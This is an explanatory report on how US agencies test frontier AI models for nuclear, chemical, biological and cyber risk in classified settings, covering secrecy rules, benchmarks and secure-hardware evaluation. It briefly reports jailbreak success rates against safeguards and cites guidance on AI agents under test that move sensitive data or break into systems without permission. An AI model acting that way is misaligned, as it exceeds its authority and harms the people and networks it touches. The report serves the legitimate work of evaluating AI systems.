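# Government testing of AI systems in classified environments: access, limits and the case for a national standard

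## What is classified testing of AI, and who carries it out?

In classified testing of AI, government specialists examine advanced AI models using secret information, working on secret computer networks or keeping their results secret. Most of what the public knows about it concerns the United States. The tests cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which are built by private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies know their own models best, but the government has information that few of their employees may lawfully see, such as how a nuclear weapon works in detail or which weaknesses foreign spies look for in military networks. Classified testing combines the two kinds of knowledge, usually by agreement and often before the company releases the model (pre-deployment testing).

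### Secrets, clearances and networks

The US government ranks classified information by the harm its release could do. Releasing Confidential information could damage national security, releasing Secret information could seriously damage it, and releasing Top Secret information could cause what the government calls "exceptionally grave damage". To read any of it, an official or contractor needs a security clearance at the right level, granted after a background investigation, and a job-related reason to see it. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file. The Atomic Energy Act puts data on nuclear weapon design into a separate category, Restricted Data, for which the Energy Department issues its own clearances.

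A classified environment consists of the computer networks that hold classified information and the rooms that house them. These networks are kept separate and have no ordinary link to the public internet, and only cleared people may enter the rooms unescorted. A commercial AI model normally runs in a company's data centre and answers over the internet, so bringing one into a classified environment takes substantial engineering work. The model itself is often a product that anyone can pay to use. The secret parts of a test tend to be the questions, the correct answers, the score at which officials start to worry, or the weaknesses found.

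### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In a typical cybersecurity evaluation, the tester gives the model a copy of a program with a known flaw, some software tools and an instruction to break in. A script then checks whether each break-in worked, and the score is the share of attempts that succeeded. Other dangers are hard to score automatically, such as a model coaching an amateur through growing a pathogen. Experts have to grade the model's advice, or compare how far people get with and without the model. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's "uplift". Testers also do red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker and probe the model without following a set procedure.

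Developers build safeguards into their models, using training and filters to make them refuse or block harmful requests. Testers learn something about the safeguards from a refusal, but very little about the model's underlying ability, which an attacker might reach by tricking the model or stealing it. For that reason, developers frequently give government testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory.

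The other complication is elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts. Suppose a model finds the flaw in one attempt out of twenty. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model cannot find it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and a determined attacker can make far more than twenty attempts. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did too little to draw out its ability.

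### Four activities that share a name

In the summer of 2026, Tim Kosiba, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a service that the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving one for security testing of classified networks. "Classified testing" is just as ambiguous, and can mean at least four different things in news reports.

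In the strictest sense, classified testing means using classified information to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. For example, a weapons scientist at a national laboratory might ask a model about nuclear devices and check its answers against classified design data, which nobody without a clearance could do reliably.

Officials may also run fairly ordinary tests and keep the results from the public. By May 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing. Such secrecy may rest on a promise to the developer rather than on classification, though the two look much the same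 from outside.

Agencies also test models they may use themselves. An intelligence agency might check how accurately a model translates foreign documents before installing it on a Top Secret network. The worry in that case is that a bad translation could mislead the agency's own analysts and whoever relies on them.

The remaining activity is deployment, in which cleared staff use a model for their work. The NSA, for example, has made experimental use of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that NSA staff were using it to test the defences of US military networks and to judge how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This work involves testing, but mostly of the networks rather than the model.

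From here on, this report focuses on testing models for dangerous abilities, whether the knowledge behind the test is secret or only its results. It still touches on the government's own use of AI because some agencies, especially the NSA, both test models and use them. An agency that tests a new model's hacking ability may also want to use that ability itself.

### Rules for models the government uses itself

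Section 6603 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 covers how intelligence agencies buy and use AI models. It is not a law on testing frontier models for danger, though a newcomer could read it that way because its title refers to "publicly available models hosted in classified environments". The text, which ETO AGORA's online archive of AI legislation reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the agencies' existing AI policies, as far as possible, to public models they host on classified systems. It also requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, and standards for a secure computing environment, at one or more levels of classification, where agencies can try a model before they acquire it.

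The standards must cover safety, along with performance, fairness, lawfulness and several other qualities. But the section's examples of "common use cases" are machine translation, object detection and object recognition. Testing a model on these tasks would show almost nothing about whether it could help someone make a nerve agent. The section places no duty on developers, and it expressly leaves departments and agencies outside the intelligence community unaffected. It also gives intelligence officers no authority to make a vendor alter a model to favour a particular viewpoint.

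The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential directive issued in June, takes the same kind of testing further. It gives the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems at suitable levels of classification, and it calls for a plan that includes a "test range" for national security uses. The systems that agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also orders agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", so the testing is meant to get working AI into service. Other programmes deal with the separate question of whether the public should worry about a model.

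### The agencies and what each one knows

Companies deal first with a small centre inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change is part of a wider rebranding of AI as "SI", which *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) traced to President Trump and technology executives. The federal government has since adopted "super intelligence" as its term for the whole field, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The new name does not imply that the centre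 now tests a new class of machine. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems", and the current description of CAISSI is nearly identical, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's expertise is in designing evaluations and interpreting their scores. It concentrates on what it calls demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's formal mandate, which is to lead "unclassified evaluations" and to coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies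 on the rest. The centre is still central to classified testing because it holds the agreements with developers. Those of May 2026 support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from across government to take part. The centre can therefore bring in a company's model and draw on people elsewhere in government who hold the classified information.

The government's experts in computer attack and defence work mainly at NSA. The agency breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it understands serious attacks from both the attacker's and the defender's side. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", those whose cyber abilities pass a secret threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). VandeHei (2026) judges in *The NSA's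 secret scramble to slow down AI* that NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models. That is a journalist's assessment, and it is more persuasive for hacking and code-breaking than for nuclear physics or biology, where the expertise is in other departments.

NSA also has an AI centre, which is easily confused with NIST's. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced it in September 2023 as the AI Security Center, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. It is housed in NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which DefenseScoop's *NSA opening AI Security Center* described as an unclassified facility outside the agency's gates, where staff can meet companies. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes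 a public mission that is mostly about protecting AI systems from theft, damage and attack or, in the agency's words, from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". This differs from measuring how dangerous a model is to other people, though both require many of the same skills.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, handles nuclear questions along with the national laboratories, whose scientists design and maintain the weapons. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden directed the department to lead, through NNSA, the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk and to help coordinate work on chemical and biological threats, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). NSPM-11 rescinded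 and replaced that memorandum in June 2026. Its public text does not repeat the nuclear assignment, although it provides for a classified annex. NNSA still has the expertise, and no other agency is an obvious substitute, but the published basis for its leading role is now weaker.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of services such as power grids, hospitals and banks. It contributes knowledge of potential victims' systems, such as which are old or unpatched and what would happen if they failed. CISA has a consulting role in the decision on covered frontier models. In October 2026 it joined the NSA and NIST centres in issuing guidance with ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent under test acts outside its user's intent, for example by moving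 sensitive data or breaking into a system it has no permission to enter (NSA, 2026). Testing a capable model can itself be hazardous, and an accident would be especially serious on a classified network.

A standing group connects these bodies. On 20 November 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department, including NSA and the department's chief digital and AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop evaluation methods together and carry out joint risk assessments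 and red-teaming exercises on subjects from radiological and biological security to conventional military capabilities. The arrangement suits risks that cross departmental lines. Assessing whether a model could help someone sabotage a chemical plant through its control software, for instance, would require people who understand the chemistry, the software and the plant, and no single agency is likely to employ all of them.

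Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It also tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

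## Why would a test of an AI model need to be secret?

AI researchers usually publish their benchmarks, the standardised tests on which they compare models, so that others can repeat the work and find its mistakes. An agency that classifies a test gives up this check. It also needs security clearances and separate networks, and anyone who discloses the test may face prosecution. The four main arguments for secrecy despite these drawbacks are that the right answers may be secret, questions stop working as a test once published, developers may game a threshold they know, and results may help attackers. Only some of these are reasons to classify a test, since keeping it private is enough to address the others.

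### Answers that nobody may check in public

Only someone who has seen real warhead designs can reliably grade what a model says about them. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not solve this problem for the developer, because the designer cannot legally tell the developer's staff which parts of the model's answers are right.

The obstacle is a legal category called Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Other information becomes classified only after an official decides that it needs protection, but Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, which is why lawyers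 call it "born secret".

The Energy Department applies this rule even to information that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on how far the rule extends.

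Under this rule, a model trained only on public text could, in principle, combine what it has learned into a description that counts as Restricted Data. The developer's staff would not know this, and an official who told them would be confirming a secret. Cleared people therefore have to grade the model's answers on computers approved for Restricted Data. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced one such system, a cloud computing environment for "Secret/Restricted Data" set up with Amazon Web Services.

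This is the strongest argument for classified testing, but it applies less to older nuclear science than to modern weapon designs and the practical know-how that weapons laboratories have never released. An expert quoted in WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan* pointed out that much about America's most advanced weapons is Top Secret, while the original nuclear science is 80 years old. A university physicist could grade many questions about that older science.

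### Questions, thresholds and results

Publishing a test can also make it less reliable. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes the test's questions and answers, a model may reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. Evaluators call this contamination. Keeping the questions private helps, but it does not always prevent contamination, because the answers may already be published elsewhere. When OpenAI released MedChemBench, a set of 99 medicinal chemistry questions drawn from 117 papers and patents, the company could not rule out that its models had already seen the published material, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026).

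Contamination is a good reason to keep a test private, but a poor reason to classify it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the security company keeps its test questions private "so they stay out of training data" and publishes every result. Its staff don't need security clearances to do this.

The argument for a secret threshold is that developers have an incentive to stay below it. If a model came under government review once it completed 30 of 50 hacking tasks, a developer that knew this could stop training at 29 or submit the model with weaker tools. The danger is real, but unpredictable tasks should protect the test better than a secret threshold. Volkswagen's diesel fraud, exposed in 2015, relied on a predictable test. The legal limits on exhaust gases were public and remained so. The company cheated by programming its cars to recognise the official test procedure and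 pollute less while it lasted.

A better argument for classifying the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409 is that publishing a precise threshold might reveal which attacks NSA considers hard to stop. But secrecy also means that a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

Results can be sensitive too, most of all in the nuclear field. A would-be bomb-maker, like the uncleared grader, can't tell whether the model's advice is correct. An official finding that a certain model answers a certain design question correctly would let the bomb-maker rely on that answer.

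In other fields the risk depends on how much detail the tester releases. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt would get past a model's safeguards against chemical-weapons requests at 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with access to both models could find out which one's safeguards are weaker by trying them, and the published comparison gives Google a reason to improve. The prompts that succeeded would be far more useful to an attacker than the percentages. An unreleased model is a harder case, because outsiders cannot try it and a spy could use a detailed report on its strengths to judge whether it is worth stealing.

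### How the four risks differ

Information about nuclear weapons is the most secret, but someone with a correct design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are extremely hard to get. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern. It does not list nuclear attacks, perhaps because of this difficulty in getting the materials. So although the case for classified testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, AI probably adds more to the danger from small groups in some other field.

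Much of the science relevant to biological threats is in journals, and experts without clearances can test a model's grasp of it. Such threats require only common laboratory equipment and modest resources, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices who had only the internet.

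Experts working in the open can also find out why a model fails to help. In a 2025 laboratory study, AI gave novices no clear advantage, and many people blamed the novices' lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) graded the advice in the participants' conversations with the models. It was frequently wrong, including on which DNA fragments to choose and how to join them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND could publish this analysis because they did not need government secrets to recognise the errors.

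In biology, a good answer key may itself be a usable set of instructions. A complete and corrected protocol for making a dangerous virus could do great harm whether or not any government had classified it. Testers have to control who reads such material, but they can do that with contracts and secure storage. Secret intelligence would help with narrower questions, such as whether a model can solve a problem that defeated a particular terrorist group.

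Some of the knowledge needed to test a model on chemical weapons is public, and some is held mainly by governments. Textbooks and patents describe many of the reactions, and a trained chemist can usually tell whether a procedure would work. Governments know more about how past weapons programmes overcame production problems, and about which purchases or by-products reveal a hidden programme. Officials could hardly publish the correct answers to a test of whether a model can help someone avoid detection.

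In cybersecurity, where a script can often grade the results, testers can build an imitation network and publish the whole exercise. They need secrecy when the target is a real military system, when the attack uses a method known only to NSA, or when the model finds a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. In the last case, the need for secrecy ends soon after users install a fix.

### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

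The best-documented classified test of a commercial model began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing nuclear weapons. The work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run through February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

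NNSA and Anthropic gave similar reasons for working together. NNSA's Wendin Smith told Axios that the agency had the right expertise for this kind of evaluation, and that there was "a national security imperative" in testing whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Anthropic wrote that the risk is hard for a private company to evaluate alone because nuclear weapons information is sensitive. Anthropic said it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations, but it did not release them, so the public does not know whether either model concerned the weapons experts.

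The work did lead to a product that Anthropic could describe. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave the company a list of indicators that help separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. They used it to build a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

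NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate more than 300 test prompts, a figure given in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the system and repeated the process.

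Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. If there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. Errors made up 3.8 percent of the whole set and 5.2 percent of the weapons queries, so the weapons queries must have been about 73 percent of the set (0.038 ÷ 0.052). That leaves only about 80 harmless prompts out of some 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 percent of harmless conversations could, with luck, label all 80 correctly.

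This matters because real traffic has the opposite mix. If ten of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would lead the classifier to flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. False alarms appeared when Anthropic began using the classifier experimentally on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. An AI system that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know that it was running.

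Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a fair objection to the concern that Claude might recite a modern warhead design, but a weaker one to the concern that a model could assemble something useful from public fragments or help with the engineering around a weapon. NNSA's unpublished results are presumably relevant to this dispute, whereas the classifier's accuracy only measures how well the system recognises suspicious conversations, not how much Claude could have contributed to them.

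President Trump later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and an NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of that technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

### Proxy questions

A tester who cannot ask a model about dangerous details can ask about related knowledge instead. A model that knows the general techniques a weapon-maker would need may well know the dangerous details too. The best-known test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not nuclear weapons.

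Such tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them, but they measure a related ability and leave the tester to guess at the one that matters. A model might choose the right reagent from four options and still be no help when an experiment fails. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, groups WMDP with tests that check factual recall and have little connection to real misuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2024 that people easily read too much into a model's success on a single task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* proposes the more demanding question of how much risk the model adds to the tools an attacker already has.

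Proxies also become too easy, and when every new model gets nearly full marks, the score cannot show which is more dangerous. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information, although a set of harder ones still separates stronger models from weaker ones.

A classified test can ask directly about the sensitive information, so evaluators don't have to guess from a model's answers to proxy questions. Cleared evaluators could also give the same models both the classified and the proxy questions and check whether the two tests rank the models similarly. If they do, officials could use the open test for routine checks and save the weapons scientists' time for the doubtful cases.

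### Withheld tests that are not classified

The other option is to ask realistic questions and keep them private. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme in which developers submit models and NIST runs them on data they have not seen. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported the launch in July. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* names three initial subjects: quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures used in quantum computing research), genomic data, and the recognition of events in video. NIST treats the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a label for material the government must protect but has not classified. It has committed to publishing the scores.

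AITE tests usefulness, so it offers no direct evidence about weapons, but it shows that a government laboratory can publish test results while keeping the questions hidden. The initial programme is small, and NIST cautions against expecting a model's score to carry over to new data and tasks.

The DualChem benchmark, released on 28 October 2026, applies the idea to a dangerous subject, chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, developed it under a research agreement signed with NIST's AI centre in February 2025. The government chose the subject, and its specialists helped to set the scope and the categories of question. Chemistry experts wrote the 600 questions, on topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Each is a realistic question that either a legitimate chemist or a criminal might ask, and none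 is an open request for a weapon.

*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on dual-use tasks without AI and about 48 percent with it. AI raised their scores by about half, but they still scored well below the best models working alone, so they may not have made full use of the help available.

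The models often recognised that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway. Sehwag found only a weak connection between identifying a risk and refusing, and the models' severity ratings agreed poorly with the experts'. Answering can be reasonable, since most people who ask how to purify a compound have ordinary reasons. But one would expect more refusals where the risk is high and the benefit low, and Sehwag told FedScoop that the results did not show this pattern (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

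Scale holds the questions back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as its policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop. But a tester who uses a model through its developer's online service has to send the developer the questions and trust it not to train on them. An evaluator who runs the model on a government network does not have to trust the developer in this way.

DualChem also omits the questions that officials would most like to ask. Its scores show that models can help a chemistry graduate with ambiguous laboratory problems. It does not test whether a model could guide that graduate through the steps where real weapons programmes have struggled, because a question precise enough to test this might reveal what the government knows.

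## How can evaluators run a company's model on a classified network?

To test an AI model on secret questions, evaluators need the model and the questions on the same system, but neither the company nor the government wants to send its part to the other. The company wants to protect the model's weights, the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The government cannot send weapons data to a company's ordinary servers.

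*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines this difficulty with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is the information that the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P_M overlaps with R_E and P_E overlaps with R_M. In classified testing, the first overlap clearly includes use of the weights. The second is less obvious, because a developer can let a test run without reading the questions. But the developer may want proof that the testers are keeping to agreed limits, and its engineers need a description of a weakness before they can fix it.

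There are four main ways to bring the two halves together.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Computing power | What could leak | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on a government computer | The government | Cleared government staff | The government supplies chips for the whole model | The weights | In use for research at Los Alamos; no published safety test |
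| Commercial cloud cleared for secret work | The cloud company, on isolated servers | Cleared government staff, possibly cleared cloud staff | Rented, within the limits of the isolated site | Weights or prompts, through the cloud operator | In use for government work; no published safety test |
| Developer's own service, with secret grading | The developer | The developer | The developer supplies it | What the government is interested in; dangerous answers | Querying is routine; no public account of the secret grading |
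| Secure hardware | The developer, which loads an encrypted copy | The evaluator | Special chips and extra engineering | Either side's secrets, if the chip has a flaw | Trials with unclassified material |

All of these need the developer's consent. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

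### Copying the weights to a government computer

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives with armed guards brought the weights of o3, one of the company's reasoning models, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The model was installed on Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 Nvidia "superchips" and no internet connection. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that by late August o3 was running there on a classified network. Scientists from the three main nuclear weapons laboratories use it from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT.

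This is the clearest public case of a leading developer's model weights on a classified government machine. The scientists are using o3 for weapons research, and nothing published suggests that they are testing whether it is dangerous. A safety test could use the same arrangement, which would protect the test questions well because the developer would see none of the prompts.

Evaluators would need much less than a supercomputer. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes, so thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, with a few more for working space. Long hacking exercises, repeated hundreds of times, need many more chips, and a chip on a classified network is no longer available for anything else. When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, several unclassified research projects lost access to it, Vox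 reported.

The developer risks someone stealing the copy of its model or the government keeping it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that persists after the work ends. The framework covers independent evaluators rather than governments, but model weights left on a government machine would be an extreme case of persistent access.

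The computer could also be kept in a secure room on the company's premises. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site evaluation because it gives the most control over sensitive material. They consider it unfeasible for now, mainly because countries would resist foreign inspectors. An American agency testing an American company's model does not face that obstacle, although it would have to get the room and the computer approved for classified information.

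A delivered copy also goes out of date. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets unless the company delivers a new copy. The developer also can't help with a test it can't watch. After reading an early audit of one of its models by the evaluation group now called METR, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues quote this as an argument against their case for privacy, but reply that deeper access would give evaluators many of the same benefits while preserving their independence.

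### Renting a cleared cloud

Some cloud companies run isolated data centres for classified government data, staffed by people with security clearances. NNSA, for example, has an Amazon system for Secret/Restricted Data. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, so government users have had this route for some time.

A cloud company's isolated data centre may suit developers better than a government laboratory does. Many developers already trust a large cloud company with their weights for commercial purposes, and the same company can install the model in its isolated data centre. The agency rents the chips instead of buying them, but it can rent only the chips in that data centre, which cannot use spare capacity from the rest of the cloud when demand is high.

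Testers also have to copy in the tools that a real attacker would have, along with the model's weights. A modern model uses search engines, code libraries and other software that it normally reaches over the internet. Without them, it may fail at a task that it could do on an ordinary network.

It is hard to tell which route US agencies use for safety tests. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models would be tested in classified environments. The NIST notice from the same month says only that the agreements "support" such testing and does not mention where the weights would go. For the NNSA tests of Claude, Anthropic refers only to "a secure environment".

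### Asking the developer's service and grading in secret

The cheapest method is to leave the model on the developer's systems. Testers write questions that contain no secrets, send them to the developer's online service, and carry the answers into a secure facility, where cleared experts compare them with classified data. The government needs almost no computing power for this. Most outside evaluations have this kind of query-only access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

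The developer can, however, record every prompt. Some companies offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store what a customer sends, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify it. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 through the company's service, they held back their fully hidden questions and used a separate "semi-private" set whose exposure they could tolerate. A leak would do more harm to an intelligence agency than to the makers of a reasoning test.

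Questions that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when a developer sees many of them. A developer would learn nothing from one question about how an alloy behaves under heat, but 50 such questions would suggest that the alloy matters to a weapon. US classification rules account for this by letting officials classify a collection of facts that are individually public. Testers could hide the real questions among hundreds of decoys, but the test would take longer.

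The model's answers are harder to handle. If a model produces a piece of weapons design that is both correct and secret, the text is already on the company's unclassified servers and the tester's unclassified computer. Taking a copy into a secure room leaves the other copies where they are. If officials ask the company to delete a particular answer, they reveal that the answer was correct.

A developer that runs the service can also turn it off, and government policies may force the developer to do so. Defense One reported that parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between the company and the administration. A copy on a government machine would have kept running.

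### Hiding both sides' secrets in hardware

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed record of the software running inside. The developer and the tester each check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted model weights, the tester sends in the encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the agreed results.

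OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each side first provided an invented stand-in for its secret, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real model or data. Staff on both sides read and approved the code. The enclave, on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud, then received the real model and data, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, all but 71 seconds of it spent writing and agreeing on the computation. The trial used public material in place of actual secrets, namely GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of biology data.

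Beers and Toner (2025) concluded in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that this trial had completed the basic research and that larger models required only engineering work, though a lot of it. Trask and colleagues, who ran the trial, were more cautious. They left for further research the problem that, when many chips work together, the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. In the trial, the tester could also see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could see the test code. Seeing the code matters in classified work because a script that checks for a secret number has to contain the number.

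OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later, more realistic trial. The auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts, in enclaves on Google's own cloud. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. The trial partly settles a doubt Tlaie and Farrell raised in 2025 about whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the trial used no classified material. The biggest models run across many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that trusted output from a single chip might not tell auditors enough.

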